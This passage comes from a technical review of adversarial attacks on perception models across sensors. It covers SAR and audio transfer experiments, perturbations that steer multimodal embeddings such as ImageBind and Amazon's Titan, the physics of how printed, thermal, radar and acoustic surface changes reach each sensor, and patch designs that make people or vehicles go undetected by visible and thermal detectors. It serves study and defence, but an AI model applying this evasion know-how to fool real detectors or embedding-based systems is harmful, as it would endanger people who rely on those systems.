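| Basic iterative attack (PGD) | 51.87% | 24.97% |
| Iterative attack with smoothed gradients (TI) | 78.67% | 42.50% |
| Generative attack (CDA) | 79.53% | 39.50% |
| Universal pattern (DF-UA) | 47.48% | 28.15% |

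Random noise misled the same models on 0.13% of images or fewer, on average, which leaves little doubt that even the weakest result here is real transfer. The image-to-video experiments lack this random-noise control.

Every attack lost at least 40% of its success when moved from measured to simulated data, even though the images represent the same vehicles and the same physical quantity. A mismatch between paired images is probably not the main reason, because the universal pattern doesn't depend on the image it is added to, yet it did only slightly better than the basic iterative attack with the simulated surrogate.

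Peng and colleagues then improved the surrogate without using any measured data. They fine-tuned it so that adding random noise to a simulated image would barely change the direction of the surrogate's gradient. They also replaced its activation functions with smoother ones and weakened some of its layers relative to the shortcut connections around them, choosing the settings that kept gradients most consistent. Success with the basic attack rose from 24.97% to 47.36%, close to the 51.87% achieved with measured data. This fits the theory that transfer depends on gradient alignment and that smoother surrogates transfer better.

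With the smoothed-gradient attack, the improved surrogate trained on simulated images reached 56.23%, still well below the 78.67% from an ordinary surrogate trained on measured images. The gap is not really closed, because the measured-image surrogate did not receive the same improvement.

A surrogate did not need to classify measured images accurately to produce effective perturbations. A ConvNeXt surrogate trained on simulated images classified 45.58% of measured images correctly, compared with 66.47% for ResNet-18, yet its perturbations succeeded more often, at 39.02%. Much of this result came from three targets, a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, but its perturbations also succeeded more often than ResNet-18's on average against the other eight.

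The researchers trained the target models on all the measured images, including those they later attacked. The near-perfect clean accuracy was therefore measured on training data, and the success rates might differ on new images.

Some evidence also suggests that SAR perturbations transfer unusually well between SAR models. In their review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) cite experiments by Chen and colleagues in which adversarial SAR images tended to transfer between models more than optical ones did. They conclude that SAR models are easier to attack.

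The measured-data results above are compatible with that. Perturbations from a ResNet-18 misled a vision transformer on 60.45% of SAR images. In the image benchmark described earlier, a similar attack with the same budget misled a vision transformer on 7.5% of photographs. But the SAR task has ten classes and small images (64 × 64 pixels), so the type of sensor is only one possible reason for the difference.

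Easy transfer among SAR models is also weak evidence that optical perturbations would transfer to them. If replacing measured radar images with simulations of the same scenes halves an attack's success, replacing them with photographs could reduce it much more.

### Waveforms and spectrograms

Much can go wrong with sound even when the sensor stays the same. Some audio classifiers take a waveform, the list of pressure readings a microphone produces. Others take a spectrogram, which shows how strong each range of frequencies is at each moment. Software computes the spectrogram from the waveform, so both kinds of model can process the same recording.

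Tian, Long and colleagues tested transfer between frequency-domain and time-domain audio models in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (IJCAI 2025). They used 1,000 one-second clips of city sounds that all their models classified correctly, and limited the change in any reading to 0.01, which is 1% of the maximum amplitude if readings run from −1 to 1.

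| Perturbation computed on | Success on waveform model | Success on spectrogram model |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform model | 96.0% | 19.0% |
| Spectrogram model | 23.7% | 88.6% |
| Both, with equal weights | 96.1% | 73.8% |
| Both, with adaptive weights | 96.6% | 89.8% |

The fall from 96.0% to 19.0% overstates the effect of changing the representation. The high figures appear to be white-box results, since those in the last two rows match the paper's results for the surrogates themselves. Transfer between two waveform models is a fairer baseline. Leaving aside one model trained to resist attacks, the equal-weights attack succeeded on 35% to 62% of clips against four waveform models that it hadn't used. That attack also used a spectrogram model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the fall would occur between any two models. The paper reports no random-noise control, so ordinary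 sensitivity to noise may account for part of the 19.0% and 23.7%.

Tian and colleagues attribute the poor transfer both to the conversion into a spectrogram and to differences in the models' architectures. They did not separate the two causes, so the failure can't be attributed to representation alone, even though it occurs within one physical modality.

The conversion cuts the waveform into short windows and applies a Fourier transform to each. The transform gives a complex number X for every frequency. Its length |X| is the strength of that frequency, and its angle, called the phase, describes the frequency's timing. An ordinary spectrogram keeps the length and discards the phase.

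This makes the effect of a perturbation depend on its timing. Suppose |X| = 10 and a perturbation adds a complex number of length 1. If that number points the same way as X, the strength rises from 10 to 11. If it is at right angles to X, the strength rises only to √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. A waveform model may react strongly to both perturbations, but the second barely changes the spectrogram.

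The models in this study used mel spectrograms, which also merge neighbouring frequencies into bands. A perturbation that strengthens one frequency in a band and weakens another may leave the band almost unchanged. Converting the waveform to a spectrogram therefore acts rather like a second sensor. A perturbation added digitally to the waveform is certain to enter the system, but it may not reach the model intact.

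An attacker who edits a spectrogram and converts it back to a waveform gets only an approximation. The spectrogram's windows overlap, so their contents have to agree, and many edited spectrograms don't match any waveform exactly. The spectrogram also lacks phase information. Tian and colleagues give this inexact conversion as a reason for the weak transfer from spectrogram models to waveform models.

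An attacker can avoid that conversion. Write F for the conversion and v for the gradient of the spectrogram model's loss with respect to the spectrogram. The gradient with respect to the waveform is then

Jᵀv,

where the matrix J contains the rates at which each entry of F(x) changes with each reading in x. This is the same form as the expression Tᵀv for a thermal camera in the theory above. Here the attacker can calculate J exactly, because the conversion is ordinary, differentiable mathematics.

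The attacks in the last two rows of the table use this gradient. They combine the outputs of a waveform model and a spectrogram model and adjust the waveform to mislead both. With equal weights, the waveform model tends to dominate, so the researchers adjust the weights at every step by comparing the models' outputs. They don't use the cosine similarity between gradients because, over so many readings, it tends towards zero and doesn't help to balance the two models.

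This is also joint design, here for two representations. The 89.8% in the last row appears to be the success rate on the spectrogram surrogate. Against five spectrogram models that the attack had not used, including one trained to resist attacks, the average success rate was 39.3%, compared with 35.4% with equal weights.

### Shared embeddings

Attacks on multimodal encoders can look like the strongest evidence for transfer between sensors. A model such as ImageBind has separate encoders for pictures, sounds, text and thermal images, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives related inputs similar embeddings, such as a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking. Other programs can then use the embedding alone to classify an input, search for matches or generate a picture.

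Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered an image or a sound so that its embedding moved close to that of an input the attacker had chosen from another modality. Let E₁ be the encoder for the perturbed input x and E₂ the encoder for the chosen input y. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that will

minimise 1 − cos(E₁(x + δ), E₂(y)),

while keeping δ small. For instance, x might be a photograph and y a sentence that has nothing to do with it. To a person, the photograph still looks the same, but a program that uses its embedding treats it as if it had the meaning of the sentence.

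The attack is targeted, and with full access to the encoders, its success rates in classification tests were above 99%. One reason is that real pairs of related inputs are only loosely aligned. Zhang and colleagues could bring a perturbed image closer to the chosen text than a real picture normally is to its own description.

The attack's target is in a different modality from the input, and often the output is too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility program that takes an image and produces a spoken description. An attacker could choose a sentence and perturb an image to match it, which would change the speech even though the program doesn't accept text. The attacker perturbs only the image. The text encoder processes an unaltered sentence, and the attacker uses its embedding as the target for the image's embedding.

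Some of the perturbations transferred, but between encoders for the same kind of input. Images altered using OpenCLIP encoders caused misclassification with ImageBind in 100% of tests and with AudioCLIP in 90%. Those rates are far above the maximum of 5% that Liu and colleagues found for targeted perturbations from a single surrogate. However, ImageBind's image encoder started from a CLIP encoder, so the surrogates may have been closely related to their target. Against Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding model, the attack succeeded on 42% of examples when the researchers started with perturbations from surrogates and refined them by querying Titan.

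The attacks also caused thermal images to be misclassified, but by the definition above, the attacker uses the thermal encoder to perturb the thermal image itself. To test transfer between sensors, one could compute δ on a photograph, add the same numbers to a thermal image of the same scene, and measure how far the thermal embedding moves compared with random noise. Although the encoders share an embedding space, their agreement on clean inputs doesn't guarantee that δ will move the thermal embedding far.

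## Physics: what one surface change does to different sensors

The digital experiments bypassed the sensor condition, which is that the second sensor must record the change. An attacker who changes a real surface has to meet this condition.

A flat white plastic board might have a black pattern on it in a layer of ink 20 micrometres (µm) thick, about a fifth of the thickness of office paper. A visible-light camera would record the pattern clearly, but other sensors may record only part of it or nothing. Simple arithmetic predicts most of the differences.

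### Wavelength, thickness and detail

A wave's wavelength is its speed divided by its frequency. Light and radio waves travel through air at about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air and 1,525 in seawater.

| Sensor | Speed ÷ frequency | Wavelength | Ink thickness, in wavelengths | Surface acts smooth if bumps are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible camera | 3 × 10⁸ ÷ 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 µm | 40 | 0.06 µm |
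| Thermal camera | 3 × 10⁸ ÷ (2.1 to 3.75) × 10¹³ | 8 to 14 µm | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.8 µm |
| 77 GHz car radar | 3 × 10⁸ ÷ 7.7 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 mm | 1/195 | 0.5 mm |
| 40 kHz ultrasound in air | 343 ÷ 40,000 | 8.6 mm | 1/430 | 1.1 mm |
| 10 kHz sonar in seawater | 1,525 ÷ 10,000 | 15 cm | 1/7,600 | 1.9 cm |

The last column gives one eighth of the wavelength. A bump of height h shortens the return path by 2h, so a bump this high shifts the reflected wave by a quarter of a cycle. Smaller bumps leave the reflected waves roughly in step, and the surface acts like a mirror. Larger bumps scatter the waves in many directions. A plastered wall is therefore rough to a camera but smooth to radar and ultrasound. The raised edges of the ink can scatter light, but they are far too low to scatter radio waves or sound.

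Wavelength also limits how much detail a sensor can separate. Diffraction, the spreading of waves that pass through an opening, blurs each point of the scene over a width of about

wavelength × distance ÷ aperture width,

where the aperture is the lens or antenna. At 10 metres, a visible camera with a lens 1 cm wide has a blur of 0.5 mm. A 77 GHz radar with an antenna 10 cm wide has a blur of 39 cm. A patch the size of a sheet of paper would fit inside the radar's blur, so even if different parts of the patch reflected radio waves differently, the radar would record only their combined echo. The moving antenna of a synthetic aperture radar gets around this limit.

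Whether a sensor records the ink depends on both the ink's thickness and the material's properties at each wavelength. Even a very thin layer of the right material can absorb or reflect strongly.

### Visible cameras and lidar

A visible-light camera records reflected light. If the white board reflects 80% of the light and the ink reflects 5%, the board is 16 times as bright as the ink. Stronger lighting brightens both but doesn't change the ratio.

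Lidar typically uses near-infrared laser light, at wavelengths such as 0.9 or 1.55 µm. An ink's visible colour doesn't determine how it reflects at these wavelengths. Carbon black absorbs both visible and near-infrared light, but many coloured dyes become nearly transparent in the near infrared, so the lidar would record the white board underneath.

The ink barely changes the distances lidar measures. Lidar times the returning light, and a surface 20 µm closer shortens the round trip by 0.13 picoseconds, whereas one 1 cm closer shortens it by 67 picoseconds. But the ink can weaken the return. The return from a large surface falls with the square of the distance, so a region that reflects one sixteenth as much light drops below the detection limit at a quarter of the distance. A black pattern could therefore leave holes in the point cloud at long range, though at short range a model that uses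 only the positions of the points would receive almost the same input as without the ink.

### Emitted and reflected heat radiation

A thermal camera records radiation that a surface emits, plus radiation from the surroundings that the surface reflects. Emissivity, e, is the fraction of ideal heat radiation that the surface emits. An opaque surface reflects the remaining fraction, 1 − e, of the radiation that falls on it. *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection* gives the total radiation reaching the camera as

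eτσT⁴ + (1 − e)τσT_env⁴ + (1 − τ)σT_air⁴.

T, T_env and T_air are the temperatures, in kelvin, of the surface, the surroundings it reflects, and the air. The air transmits a fraction τ of the radiation and adds some of its own. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴.

Suppose two regions of a surface have the same temperature but different emissivities, e₁ and e₂. The air's own radiation is the same for both regions and cancels. At short range τ is close to 1, so the contrast between them is

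(e₁ − e₂) × σ(T⁴ − T_env⁴).

The size of the emissivity difference depends on the materials. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) propose a patch that combines aluminium, with an emissivity of about 0.15, and industrial ceramic, at about 0.90, a difference of 0.75. At 300 K (27 °C), σT⁴ is 459 W/m². If the surface reflects a cold sky at 250 K, σT_env⁴ is 221 W/m², and the contrast is 0.75 × (459 − 221), or about 178 W/m². The table repeats the calculation for other surroundings and for a difference of 0.17, which is realistic for one kind of ink on a coated metal panel.

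| Temperature of surroundings | Contrast, emissivity difference 0.75 | Contrast, emissivity difference 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 K (−23 °C) | 178 W/m² | 40 W/m² |
| 290 K (17 °C) | 44 W/m² | 10 W/m² |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 0 | 0 |
| 310 K (37 °C) | −48 W/m² | −11 W/m² |

When the surroundings are as warm as the surface, the pattern disappears because the low-emissivity region emits less but reflects more, and the two effects cancel exactly. When the surroundings are warmer than the surface, the region that used to look cold looks hot.

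Reflected radiation from the surroundings can remove most of the thermal contrast in an emissivity pattern. At 300 K, emission alone would give a contrast of 344 W/m² whatever the surroundings, but when the surroundings are 10 K cooler, reflection removes 87% of it. Huang and colleagues argue that such a pattern is robust because changes in temperature scale the radiation without changing the relative contrast, which is true of emission considered alone. They acknowledge that surfaces also reflect, but hold that emission dominates when the object is warmer than its environment. Their formula for rendering patches contains only the emission term, so it will overstate how well a real patch keeps its contrast.

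Only the surroundings that the surface reflects towards the camera matter. Indoors, the air temperature is usually a good estimate of their temperature. Outdoors, as *Progress on Infrared Imaging Technology in Animal Production* notes, the sky temperature is more appropriate, and it changes with cloud cover and time of day. An upward-facing patch on a car roof may reflect cold sky while an identical patch on the door reflects a warm street, in which case the roof patch would have much more contrast.

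These figures cover the whole spectrum, but most commercial thermal cameras record only wavelengths of 8 to 14 µm, according to *Optimization of a Ge2Sb2Te5-Based Electrically Tunable Phase-Change Thermal Emitter*. Within that band, the contrasts of 178 and 44 W/m² fall to about 77 and 19 W/m², based on Planck's law, which gives the radiation at each wavelength. This calculation assumes that both emissivities are constant across the band, but the emissivities of real materials often vary.

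### The ink layer in a thermal image

Most ordinary inks, paints and plastics have similar, high emissivities at these wavelengths, even when their visible colours differ greatly. *Application of infrared thermography for estimating residual stress in ground anchors* gives a typical value of about 0.9 for paint. Sahal, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) note in *A Novel Image Inpainting Approach for Geometric Calibration* that conventional printed checkerboards give weak contrast in thermal cameras because of this similarity. *The effect of constitutive pigmentation on the measured emissivity of human skin* likewise reports no significant difference in emissivity between people with different degrees of pigmentation.

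For example, an emissivity difference of 0.02 between the ink and the board would give a contrast of 1.2 W/m² with surroundings at 290 K. At 300 K, ideal heat radiation rises by about 6.1 W/m² per kelvin, so the pattern would look like a temperature difference of about 0.2 K. A good thermal camera, whose noise may be below 0.1 K, can record that. But the pattern would be faint beside a person whose clothing is several degrees warmer than the background. The sensor condition therefore holds only weakly here, and a classifier would need to be very sensitive to the pattern to make an error.

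The material under the ink can change this. Sahal and colleagues found an emissivity difference of 0.17 between black ultraviolet-cured ink and a metallic-effect coating on an aluminium panel. With surroundings at 290 K, that would look like a temperature difference of about 1.6 K. But they heated their panels before photographing them and say they can't separate the effect of emissivity from that of uneven heating.

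A layer only about 20 µm thick can partly hide the emissivity of the surface beneath it. In *Method for emissivity measurement of semitransparent coatings at ambient temperature*, Honnerová, Martan and colleagues (2017) measured paint layers 10 and 23 µm thick. The thicker layer had an emissivity close to 1 between 5 and 12 µm, although it transmitted some radiation at certain wavelengths. Such a layer would add a lot of contrast to bare polished metal but little to plastic, which also has a high emissivity.

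This also makes the aluminium in *MEC-Patch* harder to use than it sounds. Huang and colleagues suggest coating the metal so that it looks dark to a visible camera but keeps an emissivity of about 0.15. Paint like the one Honnerová and colleagues measured would raise the emissivity to nearly that of the ceramic, so a suitable coating would have to absorb visible light while transmitting or reflecting most heat radiation.

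### Sunlight as an exception

Colour can also show up in a thermal image by changing a surface's temperature. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, photographed printed foam boards with visible and infrared cameras and found that differently coloured regions warmed by different amounts in the sun. They give black surfaces a solar absorptivity, the share of sunlight they absorb, of about 0.9, and white surfaces about 0.2. Their formula for the surface temperature is

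T = (aG/(eσ) + T_air⁴)^(1/4),

where a is the absorptivity and G is the power of the sunlight. With sunlight of 800 W/m², air at 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9 for both colours, the black regions reach 386 K and the white ones 326 K, a difference of 60 K.

The formula omits cooling by the air, so these temperatures are too high. If the air removes another 10 W/m² for each kelvin that the surface is warmer than the air, the black regions reach about 343 K and the white ones 310 K. That 33 K difference is still very large for a thermal camera. Under heavy cloud, with 100 W/m² of sunlight, the difference falls to about 4.5 K.

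Long and colleagues say that their patterns work in various weather conditions because some sunlight is always present, but this is true only during the day. At night there is no sunlight, so the two colours settle at the same temperature, which limits the attack when thermal cameras are most useful.

Visible colour is also an imperfect guide to absorptivity. About half of the sun's energy arrives outside the visible range, so two inks that look equally black can warm by different amounts. Long and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict infrared brightness from visible colour, using boards that they photographed under stable lighting. Its predictions may not hold for other inks, materials or weather.

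Thermal images also lose fine temperature patterns. Heat flows sideways through the board and blurs temperature differences over a distance of about

√(kd/h),

where k is the board's thermal conductivity, d its thickness and h the heat it loses per square metre for each kelvin. With a typical h of 15 W/m²K, the distance is about 6 mm for a plastic sheet 3 mm thick and 12 cm for an aluminium sheet 1 mm thick. A detailed pattern on a car's metal roof would therefore blur far more than the same pattern on a foam board. Sideways heat flow does not blur an emissivity pattern, which can produce contrast even when the whole surface has one temperature.

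A camera's resolution limits both kinds of pattern. Sahal and colleagues' handheld camera has 320 pixels across a 56° field of view. At 10 metres, each pixel covers about 3.3 cm of the scene, so the camera would average out narrower stripes. A camera with a longer lens could resolve finer ones. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists heat diffusion, low resolution and the single intensity channel among the reasons why fine visible patterns work poorly as infrared attacks, and uses smooth, coarse shapes instead.

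### Radar and the materials it records

The strength of a radar echo depends on an object's shape, orientation, roughness at the scale of the wavelength, and electrical properties. The electrical properties include permittivity, which measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field, and conductivity. Colour has no direct effect on the echo.

A thin layer of non-conducting ink, suspended on its own in air, would reflect a radio wave with an amplitude of about

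πd(ε_r − 1)/λ

times that of the incoming wave. Here d is the layer's thickness, λ the wavelength and ε_r the permittivity relative to empty space. With d = 20 µm, λ = 3.9 mm and a plausible ε_r of 3, the amplitude is 0.032, which is 0.1% of the incoming power. On metal, the ink has even less effect, because the electric field is close to zero at the surface of a good conductor.

Conductive ink, by contrast, can reflect or absorb much of a radar signal. A thin conducting sheet in air reflects a fraction 377/(377 + 2R) of the incoming wave's amplitude, where 377 ohms is the impedance of empty space and R is the sheet's electrical resistance per square. At R = 1 ohm, the sheet reflects about 99% of the power, so a 20 µm layer of metallic ink can be a nearly perfect radar mirror. At R = 377 ohms, it reflects 11% and absorbs 44%. You can't tell from the colour in a photograph which kind of ink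 is on the surface.

Unlike ordinary ink, some materials change a radar echo while remaining hard to notice in visible light. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Metamaterial Absorber with Broadband RCS Reduction for Solar Arrays*, built a layer for satellite solar panels that absorbs 85% of radio waves between 6.8 and 18 GHz but transmits up to 87% of visible light. A change designed for radar could therefore be nearly absent from a photograph.

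Radar absorbers are usually much thicker than ink. Conventional ones combine resistive sheets with spaces a quarter of a wavelength deep, according to *Multi-Resonant Metamaterial Absorber for Electromagnetic Absorption*. At 77 GHz, each space is about 1 mm deep, or 50 times the thickness of the ink. A structure in *Lightweight Ultra-Wideband Absorbing Metamaterials Based on Multi-Dimensional Structural Design* absorbs efficiently from 16 to 110 GHz and is 4.9 mm thick, close to a quarter of the wavelength at its lowest frequency. An attacker could choose the radar absorber and the visible pattern on top of it almost independently. This makes it easier to design for both sensors together, but it also means that a pattern computed for the camera has no particular influence on the radar.

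### Sound obeys a different equation

So far every wave has been electromagnetic. In a uniform material that does not conduct, the electric field E obeys

∇²E = με ∂²E/∂t²,

where ε is the permittivity, μ is the permeability (the material's response to a magnetic field) and ∇² measures how the field curves in space. Sound in a fluid obeys

∇²p = (ρ/K) ∂²p/∂t²,

where p is pressure, ρ is density and K is stiffness against compression. The two equations have the same mathematical form, but no material property appears in both. Changing a surface's permittivity need not change its density or stiffness. The electric field also has a direction, whereas pressure is a single number at each point.

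How much of a wave reflects at a boundary depends on the two materials' impedances. For sound, impedance is density times the speed of sound. For electromagnetic waves it is √(μ/ε), as Díaz-Rubio and Tretyakov (2020), in *Multiphysics metamirrors for simultaneous manipulations of acoustic and electromagnetic waves*, set out in comparing the two. If a wave in a material with impedance Z₁ meets a material with impedance Z₂ head-on, the share of its power that reflects is

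((Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁))².

A thick block of acrylic plastic, for example, has a relative permittivity of 2.6, a density of 1,190 kg/m³ and a sound speed of 2,700 m/s. Its electromagnetic impedance is therefore 377/√2.6, or 234 ohms, and its acoustic impedance is 1,190 × 2,700, or 3.2 million Pa·s/m. The next table applies the formula to three boundaries.

| Wave and boundary | Z₁ | Z₂ | Power reflected |
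|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, air to acrylic | 377 ohms | 234 ohms | 5.5% |
| Ultrasound, air to acrylic | 412 Pa·s/m | 3.2 million Pa·s/m | 99.95% |
| Sonar, seawater to acrylic | 1.56 million Pa·s/m | 3.2 million Pa·s/m | 12% |

The same plastic reflects almost all ultrasound in air but reflects radar only weakly. In seawater it reflects sound weakly too, because water is much closer than air to plastic in density and stiffness.

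Ultrasound does not record the printed pattern because the ink barely changes the echo. Solid ink and the plastic beneath it both have impedances thousands of times that of air, so each reflects more than 99.9% of the sound. The raised ink returns the echo 0.12 microseconds earlier, or about 1/200 of a cycle. Warming the air by about 0.01 °C would change the echo's timing by as much at a distance of 1 metre. For 10 kHz sonar in seawater, the shift is less than 1/3,000 of a cycle.

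Sensors that respond to vibration or contact record the ink mainly as added weight or height. A 20 µm layer weighs about 24 grams per square metre. On an acrylic panel 3 mm thick, this adds 0.7% to the mass and lowers the panel's vibration frequencies by about 0.3%, if its stiffness stays the same. The ink's total weight affects these frequencies far more than its fine design does. Some high-resolution touch sensors, however, can register relief as low as a few micrometres, so they could record the shape of the raised pattern, though not its colour.

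### Penetration, medium and source

Waves also differ in how well they pass through a surface. Much of a radar wave passes through a thin plastic panel, so the radar may record metal parts behind a printed car bumper. Airborne ultrasound reflects from the front of the same panel. Ordinary window glass transmits visible light but blocks most radiation at 8 to 14 µm, so a pattern behind a closed window can appear in a photograph but not in a thermal image. Díaz-Rubio and Tretyakov note that a fine wire grid can reflect microwaves almost perfectly while letting sound through.

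The material between the object and the sensor can create even larger differences between sensor families. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. At 10 kHz, a radio wave loses 63% of its amplitude in about 2.5 metres. Over a kilometre it would lose about 3,500 decibels, compared with roughly 1 decibel for sound at the same frequency. A radio-absorbing coating on a submarine's hull is irrelevant to most underwater detection because almost no radio waves reach the hull. In space, light and radio waves can travel but sound can't.

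Some mechanical sensors record waves that begin inside the object. Passive sonar, for example, records a submarine's engine noise without bouncing sound off the hull. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) models this case with a submarine that emits one sound and a separate source that emits another. The detector receives the combined sound after it has spread through the water. The model does not include a pattern on the hull, because the attacker changes the sound and not the surface.

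Like microphones, thermal cameras can detect energy that an object produces itself, such as heat radiation from a warm engine. But this radiation leaves from the object's surface, where emissivity affects it. Changing the surface can therefore alter the radiation or an echo, but not a noise that reaches the sensor without touching the surface.

### Changes that both families record

An object's size, shape, position and motion affect both electromagnetic and mechanical sensors. A board 1 metre wide spans about 257 wavelengths of 77 GHz radar and 117 of 40 kHz ultrasound, so it can reflect both strongly. Tilting the board by 10° turns the mirror-like reflection of either wave by 20°. Both echoes may then miss their sensors, even though the two waves respond to different properties of the board.

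Motion changes the frequency of an echo by 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the sensor and λ is the wavelength. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second shifts a 77 GHz radar echo by 770 Hz and a 40 kHz ultrasound echo by 350 Hz. An attacker who changes how an object moves can therefore affect both measurements.

Among electromagnetic sensors, attackers have used a patch's shape to target both visible and thermal cameras. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that infrared sensors do not capture visible patterns and visible sensors do not capture changes in heat, but both capture the outline of an insulating patch. They therefore optimise the outline for both detectors together. The sunlight example shows that they separate colour from heat too sharply, but the separation is reasonable for ordinary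 ink without strong sunlight.

Shape helps because it satisfies the sensor condition without requiring the material's colour, heat and sound properties to be related in any special way. This does not guarantee the model condition, since the same patch might appear as a white shape on dark clothing in one model's input and a cold shape on a warm body in the other's.

### Surfaces that control two kinds of wave

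A single engineered structure can control both electromagnetic waves and sound. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) tested an aluminium structure that guides waves around an object at its centre in *Molding acoustic, electromagnetic and water waves with a single cloak*. The structure has an outer radius of 10 cm and an inner radius of 4.1 cm. In separate experiments, it reduced how much a glass bottle disturbed sound and how much a metal obstacle disturbed microwaves.

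The structure works because aluminium is both very stiff compared with air and a very good conductor. Sound can't push through the metal, and microwaves can't penetrate it. For one orientation of the microwaves' electric field, each wave then obeys the same equation around the metal parts,

∇²u + (2π/λ)²u = 0,

with the same condition at their edges. Here u is the pressure for sound and the magnetic field for microwaves. If the two wavelengths match, the patterns of the waves match too. Xu and colleagues compared sound at 5 kHz with microwaves at 4.5 GHz, whose wavelengths in air are 6.9 and 6.7 cm. An ordinary camera would still record the structure, since visible light has a wavelength more than 100,000 times shorter.

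Yang, Wang and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to a thinner structure in *A metasurface carpet cloak for electromagnetic, acoustic and water waves*. They simulated a patterned aluminium layer over a bump on a flat metal surface. The layer adjusts the timing of the reflected wave at each point so that the reflection resembles one from a flat surface. The design uses a wavelength of 60 mm, which corresponds to 5 GHz for microwaves and 5.7 kHz for sound in air. One version worked for waves arriving within about 20° of head-on, but the design has not been shown to work at arbitrary angles or wavelengths.

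Díaz-Rubio and Tretyakov simulated surfaces with grooves up to 5 cm deep that steer both 3,430 Hz sound and 3 GHz microwaves, which have the same 10 cm wavelength. They also showed how to control the two waves separately, for example by sending microwaves back to their source while steering sound in another direction. Solid plastic at the bottom of a groove reflects sound from its upper surface but lets microwaves travel deeper, and a wire grid does the reverse.

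The wavelengths of common sensors don't usually match this closely. To match a 77 GHz radar, ultrasound in air would need a frequency of about 88 kHz, not 40 kHz. Díaz-Rubio and Tretyakov allow for unequal wavelengths by making the surface's pattern repeat at a distance that suits both. Such a surface needs more complicated grooves and may be large if the two wavelengths have no small common multiple.

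A surface can also absorb both kinds of wave instead of steering them. *Near-perfect sound absorption using hybrid resonance between subwavelength Helmholtz resonators* explains that ordinary porous sound absorbers become bulky at long wavelengths, while thinner resonators tend to work over a narrow range of frequencies. Radar absorbers have similar limits, but researchers have designed materials that work on both kinds of wave. *Simultaneously realizing thermal and electromagnetic cloaking by multi-physical null medium* (2023) cites work on a transparent membrane that absorbs microwaves and reduces sound, and on coatings meant to hide objects from electromagnetic and acoustic detection. *Multi-cloak invisibility, a new strategy for simultaneous acoustic and electromagnetic invisibility* (Hasanpour Tadi and Shokri, 2019) gives a theoretical design that combines several cloaking methods.

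Xu, Yang and Díaz-Rubio and their colleagues measured or simulated waves but did not test a trained classifier. Their results show that one object can satisfy the sensor condition for both families, but not whether it can also satisfy the model condition. The researchers designed for both waves jointly, using the equations for both to choose the geometry. A finely printed pattern computed only for a camera is unlikely to affect radar, sonar or a microphone, but physics does not rule out an object designed to mislead models for two of these sensors at once.

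## Trials of patches aimed at visible and thermal cameras

Many studies of visible and thermal cameras assume that a patch made for one camera will fail on the other. Wei and colleagues (not the group behind the image-to-video experiments) say that thermal cameras cannot record a visible pattern. Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, say only that infrared sensors have difficulty perceiving one. Both papers use the claim to justify designing a new patch, but neither measures it.

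The patches in these studies target object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give each box a confidence score. The system ignores boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5, so an attack succeeds if it pushes the score of a real person or vehicle below it.

### Patches designed for the visible camera alone

Long and colleagues' tests of CDUPatch come closest to measuring transfer between sensors. They digitally added several patches to paired visible and infrared images, then counted how many of the objects detected before the attack went undetected afterwards. One of the patches, AdvPatch, dates from 2019 and was designed only for visible cameras. With the detector YOLOv5 on DroneVehicle, a set of paired aerial images, AdvPatch succeeded on 29.5% of vehicles, compared with 8.8% for patches with random shapes, sizes and colours.

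The 29.5% figure for AdvPatch is not a thermal result, so it does not establish partial transfer. For their own patch, Long and colleagues also report each band separately. On their MSDrone dataset, it succeeded on 69.2% of visible and 73.8% of infrared targets with YOLOv5, and the headline rate of 71.5% is exactly the mean of the two. With YOLOv8, the rates were 63.0% and 67.4%, which average to the headline 65.2%. If the AdvPatch figure is also a mean, it could reflect 59% success in visible images and none in infrared ones.

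Another CDUPatch comparison reports visible and infrared results separately. Without the small network that predicts infrared brightness from colour, the patch succeeded on 41.3% of visible and 20.7% of infrared targets with YOLOv5, and on 38.5% and 23.3% with YOLOv8. Single-colour patches succeeded on only 4.6% to 10.9% of infrared targets, so the rates above 20% might include some transfer.

But Long and colleagues don't explain what the patch looked like in the infrared images after they removed the network. If they pasted in a grey copy of the printed pattern, it could have had much more contrast and detail than a thermal camera would record. Removing the network also lowered success in visible images by 28 points with YOLOv5, which is odd because a patch that no longer has to work in infrared should do at least as well in visible images.

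### One outline for both cameras

Wei and colleagues cut their patch from a white insulating material and optimise only its outline. The attacker needs the detectors' confidence scores but not their parameters. For each pair of images, an evolutionary search starts with 30 shapes and alters and recombines them for up to 200 rounds.

For each band, the search measures progress as

d = (s₀ − s)/(s₀ − t),

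where s₀ is the confidence without the patch, s the confidence with it and t the detection threshold. If the patch lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, d is 0.5. The attack succeeds in that band once d passes 1. The search ranks each shape by the lower of its two values of d, so a shape that works in only one band scores badly.

With YOLOv3, this method fooled both detectors on 73.33% of 120 image pairs from LLVIP, a dataset of street scenes filmed mostly at night. When Wei and colleagues ranked shapes by the sum of the two values instead, the joint success rate fell to 50.83%. A shape can have a high sum by doing very well in one band and poorly in the other. So an outline that fools one detector may not fool the other, even when both cameras record it.

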